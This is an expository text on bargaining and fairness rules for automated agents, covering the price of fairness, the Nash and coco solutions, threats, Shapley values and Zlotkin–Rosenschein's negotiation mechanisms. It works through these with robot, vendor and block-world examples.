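The table lists the outcomes from the largest total to the smallest. The percentages next to the concessions are relative concessions.

| Rule | Payoffs (A, B) | Total | A concedes | B concedes | Share of largest total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | (120, 0) | 120 | 0 (0%) | 40 (100%) | 0% |
| Equal loss | (93.3, 13.3) | 106.7 | 26.7 (22%) | 26.7 (67%) | 11% |
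| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (72, 24) | 96 | 48 (40%) | 16 (40%) | 20% |
| Nash | (60, 30) | 90 | 60 (50%) | 10 (25%) | 25% |
| Egalitarian | (40, 40) | 80 | 80 (67%) | 0 (0%) | 33% |
| Relative utilitarian | (40, 40) | 80 | 80 (67%) | 0 (0%) | 33% |

Minimax play is missing because it does not select an outcome here. Either robot can block the corridor, so every strategy has a worst case of 0.

A loses two units for each unit B gains, so the total falls by one for each unit B gains, and the share lost is B's payoff divided by 120. Without a common unit, the robots can be compared only by their relative concessions.

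Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, gave the last column its name. The price of fairness is

(largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total.

The loss in total utility is small when two agents have equal ideal payoffs. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the bound on this loss for the Nash solution from 8.6 to 6.7 per cent, which is the best possible. In the worst case, the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.27), and the Nash solution is about (0.68, 0.5), with a total of 1.18 instead of 1.27. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide when the ideal payoffs are equal, and they can lose up to 11 per cent. This happens when the line runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5). They then choose (2/3, 2/3), while the Nash solution chooses (1, 0.5), which has the largest total.

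The corridor exceeds both bounds because A's ideal payoff is three times B's. For ideals of 120 and 40, the general formula from Bertsimas and colleagues gives an upper bound of 44.5 per cent on the Nash solution's loss. The largest loss that can actually occur is a third, when taking turns brings no advantage and the efficient edge is a straight line from (0, 40) to (120, 0). The Nash solution is then (60, 20), with a total of 80 out of a possible 120. As the stakes become more unequal, the worst loss approaches one half but cannot exceed it, because the Nash solution gives each of two agents at least half of its ideal gain.

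More agents can make the loss much larger. Suppose two corridors lie one behind the other. One robot needs the first corridor, another needs the second, and two more need both at once. Each robot earns 1 if it can work all day. The largest total is 2, which leaves nothing for the robots on the long route. The Nash solution gives those robots 1/4 each and the other two 1/2 each, for a total of 1.5, a loss of 25 per cent. Equal gains give every robot 1/3, a loss of 33 per cent. A robot on the long route uses time in both corridors, so the others lose two units for every unit it gains.

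Unequal stakes cause a greater loss in total utility when there are more agents. For the three robots whose full days are worth 100, 100 and 1, equal gains would give each robot about 0.98. The third robot would work almost the entire day, and the total would be less than 3, compared with a maximum of 100. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each robot a third of the day, for a total of 67. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* proves that the loss is largest when one agent has a very large ideal payoff and all the others have very small ones, and that in the worst case it approaches 100 per cent as the number of agents grows.

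Rescaling the utilities does not help when the units have a meaning of their own. The same paper gives the example of allocating donated kidneys, where patients' gains are quality-adjusted years of life. In 2021, 43,617 patients joined the American waiting list and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. Maximising the total number of years disadvantages groups who can expect fewer years from a transplant. Rescaling everyone's best prospect to 1 would hide the years that a fairer rule gives up. The paper also cites a study of the American heart transplant system, in which proportional fairness (the Nash product for many agents) gave up less total benefit than a rule that favours the worst-off.

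### From the sum through the product to the minimum

In the table the Nash solution lies between the largest sum and equal gains. This holds for any two agents, as Rachmilevitch (2015) recounts in *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem*, because a small move along the efficient edge from the Nash solution changes both gains by the same percentage, in opposite directions. If A gains more than B, 1 per cent of A's gain is larger than 1 per cent of B's. A move in A's favour therefore raises the sum, while a move in B's favour brings the gains closer together.

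Rachmilevitch also shows that, for two agents, the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions. This is a justification for the Nash solution that doesn't need the independence axiom. Someone who cares about both the total and equality, but doesn't know the right units for comparing the agents, can use the Nash solution and get an outcome between the two whatever the units are. With three or more agents, no scale-invariant rule always lies between them.

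In *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, Rachmilevitch (2014) argues that the compromise favours total gains over equality. One way to see why is to compare the Nash solution with a rule that maximises the sum of the gains plus the smallest gain, and so counts each unit for the worse-off agent twice. When the agents' ideals are equal, the Nash solution gives each agent at least half of its ideal, so neither gains more than twice as much as the other. Giving the worse-off agent another unit then takes at most two units from the other agent, so the rule that counts those units twice would go at least as far towards equality as the Nash solution does.

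This version of the claim depends on the agents having similar stakes. In the corridor, A gains exactly twice as much as B, and the averaging rule ranks every point on the efficient edge equally. If A's payoffs were twice as large, A would go first every day under the averaging rule. The Nash solution would still give B 30, so it would be closer to equality than the averaging rule's outcome.

A single formula connects the sum, the product and the minimum. *Alpha-fairness* maximises the sum, over all agents, of

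gain^(1−α) / (1 − α),

where α is at least 0, with the logarithm of the gain taking the place of this expression when α = 1. At α = 0 it is the plain sum. At α = 1 it is the sum of logarithms, which gives the Nash solution. As α grows without limit, the smallest gain dominates and the outcome approaches the egalitarian one.

The parameter α determines how to weigh one agent's extra unit against another's. If A's gain is k times B's, an extra unit for B counts k^α times as much as an extra unit for A. On the corridor's edge, giving B one more unit takes two from A, so the best point is where k^α = 2.

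| α | Payoffs (A, B) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (120, 0) | 120 |
| 1/2 | (80, 20) | 100 |
| 1 | (60, 30) | 90 |
| 2 | (49.7, 35.1) | 84.9 |
| No limit | (40, 40) | 80 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-loss outcomes also lie on this edge, at α of about 0.63 and 0.36 respectively. These values hold only for the corridor, because both rules depend on the ideal payoffs, which do not appear in the formula.

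Only α = 1 gives an answer that is independent of units. With any other value, a designer needs a common unit and has to decide how much one agent should give up for another. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) treats the design of an objective as a choice between efficiency and fairness. The fleet's owner can start by deciding, for example, how many euros A should give up for B to earn one more when A already earns twice as much as B. Two euros corresponds to α = 1, and four to α = 2.

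## Side payments and threats

The two hot-dog vendors earn the most in total when vendor 1 works at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, but this plan leaves vendor 2 with less than it can guarantee itself. They can solve this problem with a *side payment*, which is a transfer from one agent to another, in a currency both value, as part of an agreement. The vendors can then choose the plan that earns the most and divide the proceeds. Vendor 2 needs at least 20 to agree. Vendor 1 can pay up to 300, because vendor 2's absence from the beach raises vendor 1's takings from 300 to 600.

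Payments can also change which actions are in an agent's own interest. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players can make binding promises of payment before a game begins. In its Prisoner's Dilemma example, each player promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating. With Baumann's payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 and 0 if only one defects), a promise of 1 exactly offsets the advantage of defecting. Any larger promise makes cooperation better whatever the other player does, and if both cooperate, the two payments cancel out. More generally, if a player gains less from an action than the others lose, the others can pay the player to give it up and still be better off.

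Any payment between 20 and 300 makes both vendors better off than crowding the beach, so they still need a rule for setting the amount.

### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, propose the *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value. It relies on the fact that each player's payoff equals the average of the two payoffs, plus or minus half the difference between them:

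u₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 + (u₁ − u₂)/2

u₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 − (u₁ − u₂)/2

Every two-player game is therefore the sum of a team game, in which both players get the same, and a zero-sum game.

| Vendor 1, vendor 2 | Payoffs | Team game, each vendor | Zero-sum game, vendor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | (120, 40) | 80 | 40 |
| Airport, beach | (240, 200) | 220 | 20 |
| Beach, airport | (600, 80) | 340 | 260 |
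| Beach, beach | (300, 100) | 200 | 100 |

In the team game, the vendors can get at most 340 each. In the zero-sum game, vendor 1 does better at the beach wherever vendor 2 goes, and vendor 2 then limits its loss to 100 by going there too. The coco value adds the two results, which gives 340 + 100 = 440 for vendor 1 and 340 − 100 = 240 for vendor 2. To reach it, the vendors serve both places, earn (600, 80), and vendor 1 pays 160 to vendor 2. This payment is halfway between the least vendor 2 would accept and the most vendor 1 would pay. Nobody plays the zero-sum game, which is only used to measure how much stronger one vendor's position is.

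Without payments, the vendors can only vary how often each has the beach, and vendor 1 gains three dollars for every dollar vendor 2 gives up. The table compares the outcomes, with (300, 100) as the disagreement point throughout.

| Rule | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (360, 160) | 520 |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | (420, 140) | 560 |
| Equal loss | (480, 120) | 600 |
| Largest sum that leaves neither below (300, 100) | (540, 100) | 640 |
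| Coco value, with payments | (440, 240) | 680 |

Once payments are possible, the rules in the first three rows of the table also lead to (440, 240). The vendors have 280 to share above the disagreement point, and each dollar one gives up goes to the other. This makes their positions symmetric, so each of these rules gives each vendor 140 more than the disagreement point. Kalai and Kalai point out that the solutions of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten also coincide here. Maximising the sum still determines the plan, but it cannot determine the payment, because every division has the same total.

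Both vendors do better at the coco value than at the Nash solution without payments, but side payments don't benefit both vendors under every rule. Under the equal-loss rule, vendor 1 gets 480 without payments and only 440 with them. Payments raise vendor 2's ideal payoff from 180 to 380 but vendor 1's only from 540 to 580, so vendor 2 can now claim to be conceding much more.

In the corridor, the largest total is 120, when A goes first all day. Either robot can cause a deadlock, so neither has an advantage in the zero-sum game, and the coco value is (60, 60). B's owner receives 60 for standing aside, although B's own deliveries could never earn more than 40. Such payments prevent waste, but they also reward the ability to obstruct. If A's stakes were a thousand times larger, B's owner would receive 60,000 a day.

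### Five axioms and a broken sprinkler

Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only solution that meets five axioms when both players know the game.

1. *Efficiency.* The players' values add up to the largest possible total.
2. *Shift invariance.* Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value and does not affect the other's.
3. *Monotonicity in actions.* Losing an action never raises a player's value.
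4. *Payoff dominance.* A player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome has at least as high a value.
5. *Invariance to redundant strategies.* An action that only reproduces a mixture of other actions makes no difference.

Games with private information need a sixth axiom, that having less information never raises a player's value.

For the proof, we shift the payoffs so that the coco value is (0, 0). The largest total is then 0, and player 1 has a strategy that guarantees it at least as much as player 2 gets. We give player 2 an extra action that pays both players 0. This cannot lower player 2's value, and the largest total is still 0, so it cannot raise player 1's. Next, we remove all of player 1's options except the strategy with that guarantee, which also cannot raise player 1's value. Player 1 now always gets at least as much as player 2, so by payoff dominance (with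 a tiny shift to deal with ties), player 1's value is at least as high as player 2's. The extra action keeps the largest total at 0, so player 1's value is at least 0. Since neither change could raise it, it was also at least 0 in the original game. The same argument applies to player 2, so both values are 0.

Monotonicity in actions is the most debatable axiom. Kalai and Kalai defend it with two neighbours who share a lawn. If one waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both water it or neither does, they get nothing. The coco value is (3, 3), so one waters and the other pays 2. Suppose neighbour 2's sprinkler breaks. Neighbour 1 would water the lawn anyway, for a payoff of 1, so neighbour 2 might expect to get 5 without paying. But then each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The coco value is still (3, 3) even with the broken sprinkler,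 which removes this incentive.

Neighbour 1 could also make a commitment by telling a gardener to water the lawn only if neighbour 2 pays 4. Kalai and Kalai see the coco value as a balance between such competing commitments. They concede that the value seems less fair if neighbour 1 owns the lawn and neighbour 2 merely enjoys looking at it.

The coco value applies only to two players who can make binding agreements, pay each other, and are risk-neutral. Kalai and Kalai warn that countries may not find an arbitrator who can enforce such a deal. When the players have private information, their general method also requires that they can verify payoffs afterwards.

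A harmless contest can sometimes replace this check. In one of their examples, two wrestlers compete for $1,000 and can earn another $500 between them by choreographing a good show. If they disagree about who would win a real fight, they can hold one in private and base the side payment on the result.

### Choosing what happens without a deal

The division of the money depends on the disagreement point, which the agents may be able to change. Harsanyi and Selten, whom Kalai and Kalai quote, distinguish *fixed threats*, where the situation determines what happens without an agreement, from *variable threats*, where each side can commit to a particular form of retaliation.

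In Nash's 1953 model of variable threats, both players first choose what they will do if talks fail. The resulting payoffs become the disagreement point, and the players then receive the Nash bargaining solution for it. Knowing this, each player chooses the threat that leads to the best agreement for itself. Both vendors threaten to go to the beach, which is also what they would do without any agreement. In other games, the best threat can be an action that nobody would otherwise take.

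Suppose A's owner can order its robot to park in front of B's charger if talks fail. This would cost A 2 a day and B 20, so the disagreement point would move from (0, 0) to (−2, −20). With side payments, the owners still have 120 to divide. That is 142 more than they would have without a deal, so each gains 71 and the payoffs are (69, 51). A's owner gets 9 more than without the threat, which is half the difference between the harm to B and the harm to A, and the robot never has to park there. Without payments, the threat helps A even more, because the Nash solution moves from (60, 30) to (79, 20.5).

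If parking there cost A 30, the threat would hurt A more than B, and using it would reduce A's share. Kalai and Kalai consider this an advantage of the coco value over rules that start from the players' security levels. B's security level would still be −20, because A could hold B to that however much A lost by doing so, and A's would be 0. Dividing the remaining 140 equally would give A 70 and B 50, rewarding A for a threat it would be foolish to carry out.

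Suppose B's owner can make the same kind of threat, one that would reduce B's payoff by 2 and A's by 20. With side payments, choosing threats is then a separate game.

| | B makes no threat | B threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no threat** | (60, 60) | (51, 69) |
| **A threatens** | (69, 51) | (60, 60) |

Each owner does better by threatening, whatever the other does. If preparing the threat costs 3 a day, both still prepare it and end up with 57 each. A breakdown in talks would now cost each of them 22, whereas before it would have cost nothing.

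The coco value also depends on alternatives that would not affect the agreement under alternating offers. Suppose a manufacturer can make an item for 20 and a distributor can sell it for 100. They share the profit of 80 equally. If another buyer then offers the manufacturer 50, the manufacturer could make 30 without the distributor. The coco value becomes 55 for the manufacturer and 25 for the distributor. Under alternating offers each would still get 40, because the manufacturer would make only 30 by selling to the other buyer.

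### Should a rule reward threats?

Under the coco value, every extra euro of harm that A can threaten at no extra cost to itself adds 50 cents to A's payoff. If parking in front of the charger cost B 200, the payoffs would be (159, −39). A's owner would get more than the corridor earns, and B's owner would pay 39 and be worse off than in the original deadlock. Agents that expect this rule therefore have a reason to develop more harmful actions, even if they would prefer never to use them.

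The coco value rewards threats partly because of monotonicity in actions. The proof limits a player to its most competitive strategy and assumes that restoring its other actions cannot make it worse off. B might accept poor terms if a fault had left A stuck in front of the charger, but it doesn't follow that B should accept the same terms when A's owner could order A to move. Defenders of the coco value can reply that some of the objection to threats belongs in the utilities, since harming others lowers the utility of an owner who dislikes doing it, but this doesn't answer the objection when the owner doesn't mind.

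A simple remedy is to require each agent's fallback to be its best response to the other's. Parking at the charger costs A 2, so that threat would no longer count, and the disagreement point would return to (0, 0). But a game can have several such pairs of fallbacks, and a small change in payoffs can greatly change the outcome. If parking there earned A one cent, the threat would count in full, and A's payoff would rise from 60 to about 70.

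The *ROSE value* (for "random-order surplus extraction"), proposed by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, avoids this jump. It is calculated as if chance decided which agent commits to a strategy first. The second agent would respond in its own interest, but the first can pay it just enough to do something else. Both then switch to the plan with the largest total utility, and the second agent keeps whatever the switch adds to the total.

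For the vendors, the calculation goes as follows.

- If vendor 1 moves first, it takes the beach. Vendor 2 could earn 100 there too, so vendor 1 pays it 20 to go to the airport. The payoffs are (580, 100).
- If vendor 2 moves first, it takes the beach. Vendor 1 could earn 300 there too, so vendor 2 pays it 60 to go to the airport, which leaves vendor 2 with 140. Vendor 1 then proposes to swap places, guarantees vendor 2 its 140, and keeps 540.

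The average is (560, 120). Under this rule, A's threat to park at the charger would leave A with 2 less. The threat would reduce what B can get by 20, so A could win B over by offering less, but it would also reduce the total by 22.

The ROSE value also has drawbacks. Vendor 2 gets half as much as under the coco value, even though it goes to the beach because that is its best choice, not to harm vendor 1. Threats to harm the other agent only if it refuses to cooperate also still work, although the threatener can gain no more than it would get if the other agent gave in completely. With the broken sprinkler, the ROSE value is (1, 5), which brings back the incentive to break one's own sprinkler. Only the coco value satisfies all five axioms, so any rule that stops rewarding threats has to violate at least one of them.

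Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, suggests basing the disagreement point on what happens when one member is absent, rather than on a fight. For one person, the best outcome is whatever that person prefers. For a larger group, the rule first finds the best outcome for each smaller group that remains when one member is absent. A person's disagreement payoff is the lowest they get in any of these outcomes, and the group then uses the Nash solution. In the corridor, A earns 120 if B is absent and nothing if A itself is absent, so its disagreement payoff is 0. B's is also 0, and the outcome is (60, 30). The charger threat has no effect, because A has no reason to carry it out when B is absent.

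Kosoy's rule also limits the influence of people with hostile preferences. Suppose that n people each get 1 if they exist and 0 otherwise, while a misanthrope loses 1 for each of them who exists. If the disagreement point were an empty world, the misanthrope could gain nothing from an agreement. Under Kosoy's rule, the misanthrope's disagreement payoff is −n, because the others would all exist if the misanthrope were absent. Each of the n people then exists with probability n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two people and about 99 per cent for a hundred. The rule requires judging how good a world would be for a person who is not in it, which is hard for people and easier for robots that earn money.

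However, an agreement that ignores the parties' real power may not last, because an agent that would do better in a conflict has a reason to leave. This is a strong argument for counting vendor 2's move to the beach, which it would certainly make if talks failed, but a weaker one for counting A's threat. A's owner would have no reason to carry out the threat after talks failed, unless the owner had made a commitment or wanted a reputation for keeping its word. If the owner has made a commitment and B ignores it, both lose, so safeguards that make carried-out threats less harmful are useful whichever rule the agents adopt.

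A bargaining rule can respect outside options without rewarding every improvement in them. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) maximises the product of individual gains and treats the outside options of each *coalition*, a group of agents acting together, only as a constraint. Suppose firms X, Y and Z can earn 120 together, X and Y can earn 90 without Z, and no other pair or single firm can earn anything. An equal division would give X and Y 80 between them, so they would leave. The constrained solution gives them 45 each and Z 30. If X and Y could earn only 70 on their own, that option would not affect the agreement, and each firm would get 40.

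### The Shapley value and larger groups

The *Shapley value* takes full account of what each coalition can earn. If the players join one at a time in random order, a player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds to what the group can earn. Firm Z adds 30 if it joins last and nothing otherwise. It joins last in a third of the possible orders, so it gets 10, and X and Y get 55 each.

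This calculation takes for granted that a coalition's earnings don't depend on what the other players do. In a game with threats they do depend on it. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, use a solution that goes back to Nash, Shapley and Harsanyi. Each coalition plays an imaginary zero-sum game against everyone else, and its *threat power* is the largest difference between the two sides' total payoffs that it can guarantee. The threat power of the whole group is simply its largest total. Chen, Richley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, give the formula

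value of i = (1/n) × Σ [threat power of S / C(n − 1, |S| − 1)],

where the sum includes every coalition S that contains player i, |S| is the number of players in S, and C(n − 1, |S| − 1) is the number of coalitions of that size that contain i. In other words, we average the threat power of i's coalitions of each size and then average over the sizes. Vendor 1 has a threat power of 300 − 100 = 200 alone, and the two vendors have 680 together, so vendor 1's value is (200 + 680)/2 = 440. With two players, the result is always the coco value.

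One of Kohlberg and Neyman's axioms requires equal payoffs when no coalition has an effective threat against the rest. Suppose the three robots whose full days are worth 100, 100 and 1 share a corridor that only one can use at a time. Any of them can block it, so every coalition can hold the difference between its payoff and everyone else's to 0, and no coalition has an effective threat. The three owners therefore split the 100 equally, even though one robot's work is worth only 1. With more agents, obstruction can be even more profitable relative to the obstructor's own work.

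Extending the coco axioms themselves to larger groups is harder. Rachmilevitch showed in 2019 that, for more than two players, they are inconsistent with a mild condition about players who have no effect on the game. Kohlberg and Neyman include a condition of this kind but start from different axioms.

The computation also grows quickly, because n players form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, more than a million for 20 players. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the values from a sample of coalitions. They also study games with many steps, in which one can either calculate threat power over the whole game or apply the formula again at each step. The two methods agree for two players but can give different values for three.

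*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (Rachmilevitch, 2025) connects the coco approach to bargaining without side payments. It introduces a similar decomposition for bargaining solutions and an axiom based on it. The Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies this axiom.

In the corridor example, the coco value and the Nash solution coincide if the owners count each of B's units as two of A's. On the efficient edge, each extra unit for B means two fewer for A, so the rescaled total, x + 2y, is 120 everywhere on the edge. Neither robot has an advantage in a deadlock, so the coco value is 60 each. In the original units, that is 60 for A and 30 for B, which is the Nash solution. The robots can reach it by lottery without any payment.

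## Conflict rules in planning agents

A planning agent starts with a goal and searches for actions that reach it. Bargaining rules need utilities, so the designer must first derive them from the agent's goals and plans. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* shows how to do this for two programs whose designers have different interests.

A *state-oriented domain* consists of the possible states of the world, the agents, the joint plans that move the world from one state to another, and the cost of each agent's *role* in each joint plan. A goal is a set of states, and an agent either reaches one of them or fails. One agent's actions can have good or bad side effects on the other. For example, a husband who drives to work leaves his wife without the car, but if she drives it to a baseball game at the weekend, she frees the garage for his carpentry.

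If the roles are unequal, the agents can draw lots for them. Suppose the roles in one joint plan take 6 and 3 units of work, and those in another take 5 each. The first plan takes less work in total, and an even lottery over its roles gives each agent an expected 4.5 units. This works only if both agents can play both roles and each role takes the same work whichever agent plays it, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume.

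### What a goal is worth

One possible measure of an agent's gain is the effort it saves compared with reaching its goal alone. But agents can interfere with each other so much that every joint plan requires extra effort from at least one of them. If three agents need a communication line that only two can use at once, one has to wait, which it would not have to do alone. By this measure, no deal would be acceptable to all three.

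Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore give each goal a *worth*, the highest expected cost the agent would bear to reach it. The agent's gain is this worth minus the expected cost of its role. If talks fail, the world stays as it is and both agents normally get 0.

They distinguish three main kinds of encounter, using examples in which agents move blocks between numbered slots on a table. Picking up a block costs 1, as does putting it down.

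- In a *cooperative* encounter, both agents prefer a deal to having the world to themselves. For example, each wants its own block alone in the slot where the other's block stands. Either agent would need four operations to do this alone, because it would first have to clear the slot. Together, they lift both blocks and put them down again, at a cost of 2 each.
- In a *compromise*, each agent would rather be alone, but a deal is still better than nothing. Suppose each wants its block in the other's slot, on top of another block. Alone, an agent would simply put its block on the other's, at a cost of 2. Reaching both goals costs 8, because two more blocks have to serve as bases. One role costs 6 and the other costs 2.
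- In a *conflict*, no acceptable joint plan reaches both goals. For example, one agent wants the white block on the black one, and the other wants the black block on the white one.

An encounter can also be cooperative for one agent and a compromise for the other.

A deal that reaches both goals must meet two conditions. The goals' combined worth must be at least the total cost, and each goal must be worth at least the cost of the lower-cost role, because no lottery can bring an agent's expected cost below that. Suppose that in the compromise example, agent 1's goal is worth 3 and agent 2's is worth 6. The total cost is 8, which leaves a surplus of 1. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, like Nash, choose the deal with the largest product of gains, and they use the sum only to break ties. Agent 1 gets the lower-cost role with probability 7/8, so the expected costs are 2.5 for agent 1 and 5.5 for agent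 2, and each gains 1/2.

If an agent would do any amount of work to reach its goal, the goal has no finite worth from which to measure the agent's utility. For such cases, Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose *tidy* agents, which clean up after themselves. Each offers to do enough of the joint plan that the other does no more work than it would alone. Two tidy agents can always find a deal if some joint plan reaches both goals.

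### Tossing a coin

Agents in conflict can toss a coin to decide which of them reaches its goal. If agent 1's goal has worth w₁ and costs c₁ to reach alone, it gains w₁ − c₁ by winning, and likewise for agent 2. When agent 1 wins with probability p, the product of the expected gains is

p(1 − p)(w₁ − c₁)(w₂ − c₂).

The worths and costs only multiply p(1 − p), so the product is largest at p = 1/2 whatever their values. The sum is largest when the agent with more to gain always wins. The table shows the outcomes under the main rules if agent 1 gains 8 by winning and agent 2 gains 2.

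| Rule | Chance that agent 1 wins | Expected gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1 | (8, 0) | 8 |
| Equal loss | 0.8 | (6.4, 0.4) | 6.8 |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | (4, 1) | 5 |
| Egalitarian | 0.2 | (1.6, 1.6) | 3.2 |

Relative utilitarianism is indifferent between all these coins, because anything that raises one agent's relative gain lowers the other's by the same amount.

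Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe tossing a fair coin as fair but inefficient, and always letting the agent with more at stake win as efficient but unfair. With side payments, that agent could always win and pay half of its gain to the other, but their agents have no money. An agent whose goal is already satisfied won't agree to any toss, since it can keep what it has by refusing.

Agents with conflicting goals can still cooperate before they toss the coin. In one example, agent 1 wants a block moved to the right and agent 2 wants it moved to the left, but both also want to reverse a stack of two other blocks. Doing everything alone costs 10, of which 8 is for the stack, and each goal is worth 12. If they toss the coin at the start, each expects ½(12 − 10) = 1. If they reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss the coin for the remaining block, each expects

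½(12 − 2) − 2 = 3.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein give this figure as 4, but that leaves out the work the loser has already done on the stack.

The agents can also cooperate after the toss. Suppose each wants to reverse a different stack and leave the other's stack as it is. Each goal is worth 10, and reversing a stack costs 8 for one agent working alone or 2 each for two working together. If the winner works alone, each agent's expected gain before the toss is 1. If the loser has to help, it is ½(10 − 2) − ½ × 2 = 3. This is more than the 2 that either would gain if it were alone in the world, even though their goals have nothing in common. The arrangement depends on binding commitments, because the loser works for a goal it doesn't share.

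Two agents sometimes prefer a coin toss to a plan that reaches both goals. In one example, the full plan costs each agent 24 on average. They can instead do only the shared part of the plan, at a cost of 4 each, and then toss a coin to decide which agent goes on to reach its own goal, at a further cost of 10. If each goal is worth w, the average gain per agent is w − 24 from the full plan and w/2 − 9 from the toss, so the toss is better when w is below 30. Zlotkin and Rosenschein set w at 26, so the toss doubles each agent's average gain from 2 to 4.

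### Pretending not to care

Under the product rule, an agent with a more valuable goal does more of the work. In the compromise example, agent 2 expects to do 5.5 units of work because its goal is worth 6. If it claimed the goal was worth only 5, the apparent surplus would be 0, so it would do 5 units and its true gain would double to 1. But if agent 1 also understated its goal's worth, the agents would find no deal.

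Agents can also lie about their goals. In another example, each agent's goal costs 8 to reach alone, and a joint plan with roles costing 2 and 6 reaches both goals. Truthful agents draw lots for the roles and gain 4 each on average. If agent 1 instead claims a less specific goal that would cost it only 2 alone, it can refuse any role that costs more than 2, so agent 2 has to take the role that costs 6. The final state still satisfies agent 1's real goal, and its gain rises from 4 to 6 while agent 2's falls to 2.

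Understating a worth has no effect in a pure coin toss, because the fair coin doesn't depend on it, but it benefits an agent when the agents also share work. Suppose the two stacks from the earlier example are worth 8 each, and truthful agents would gain 2 each. Agent 1 pretends that it would accept another outcome, which it could reach alone for 6. This decoy reduces its apparent worth to 6, although the agents never carry it out, because working together on the real goal takes less work. The product of the apparent gains is now largest when agent 1 wins with probability 13/24, which raises its true gain to 2.33. Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead use a probability of 4/7, which equalises the apparent gains and raises agent 1's true gain to 2.57.

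### Strict and tolerant negotiation

Two agents approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends can see where the other is going, but not how long it would be willing to wait. For such cases, Zlotkin and Rosenschein have both agents declare at the same time how much their goals are worth to them. If each declares at least what it would cost to achieve its goals alone, they apply the product rule to the declared worths. If only one does, it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or go ahead alone. If neither does, a *strict* mechanism ends the talks, while a *tolerant* one lets them continue.

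In the earlier example, each goal costs 8 to achieve alone, and the two together cost 8 in total. If each goal is worth 10, each agent declares a worth of 8, the lowest declaration that does not let the other agent set the terms. Each then bears a cost of 4, and neither can do better by changing its declaration. This holds under both mechanisms.

The mechanisms differ if neither goal is worth reaching alone. If each goal is worth 6 and both agents declare this, the strict mechanism ends the talks, and each agent loses a possible gain of 2. The tolerant mechanism lets them share the work at 4 each, but it also gives them a reason to lie. If agent 1 declares 2 while agent 2 declares 6, agent 1 gets the role with less work and gains 4, while agent 2 gains nothing. If both declare 2, there is no deal. The strict mechanism therefore gives up efficiency for stability, while the tolerant one is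 efficient but unstable. Zlotkin and Rosenschein add that agents may seldom know enough about each other to exploit this.

This example seems to contradict their assumption that no rational agent would declare more than its true worth. If both agents overstated their worth as 8, the strict mechanism would let them share the work, and each would gain 2. Neither would then want to declare less, because the other could insist that it take the role that costs 6. Overstating can therefore help agents get past a strict entry requirement, even though the product rule usually rewards understating.

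As a compromise, Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that each agent declare its cost of working alone plus half of the extra cost of reaching both goals. In the earlier example with worths of 3 and 6, each agent would declare 2 + 2 = 4, but Agent 1 can declare only 3. The declarations then total 7, so the agents miss a deal that costs 8, even though their true worths total 9. Neither mechanism makes honest declaration the best strategy.

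### The Clarke tax

As in the corridor, the sum rule rewards exaggeration. In the coin-toss example, agent 2 could win every time by declaring 9 instead of 2, and the actual total would fall from 8 to 2.

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, propose resolving conflicts between agents with a procedure that the economist Edward Clarke devised for public decisions. Each agent declares a value for every option, and the option with the largest total wins. An agent whose declaration changed the result pays a tax equal to the loss it caused the others, measured by their declared values.

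In the corridor, A's owner declares a value of 120 for letting A go first and 40 for taking turns. B's owner declares 0 and 40 for the same plans. A goes first, but without A's declaration the robots would have taken turns, which B's owner values 40 more. A's owner therefore pays a tax of 40 and keeps 80, while B's owner pays nothing. To make the robots take turns, B's owner would have to declare more than 80 for that plan and then pay a tax of 80 for an outcome worth 40. A's owner could avoid the tax only by letting the robots take turns, which would yield 40 instead of 80.

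The general argument is short. After the tax, agent i's payoff is

(its true value for the chosen option) + (the others' declared total for that option) − (the others' highest declared total for any option).

Agent i's declaration cannot affect the last term. The mechanism chooses the option that maximises agent i's *declared* value plus the others' declared total, so if agent i declares its true values, the chosen option also maximises its own utility. This holds whatever the others declare, so an agent need not guess whether they are honest.

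Ephrati and Rosenschein cite Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that, with more than two alternatives, any choice rule that nobody can manipulate makes one agent a dictator. The Clarke tax avoids this result by charging the agents, but it requires them to value the options in a common currency.

The tax must not go to the voters. If B's owner received it, that owner could declare 79 for taking turns, and A would still go first but its owner would pay 79. Ephrati and Rosenschein therefore divide the agents into groups whose goals involve the same objects and give each group's tax to outsiders. The two robot owners keep only 80 of the 120, no more than they would earn by taking turns. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, describe such waste as the price of stability. The tax usually shrinks as the group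 grows, because a single vote is less likely to decide the result.

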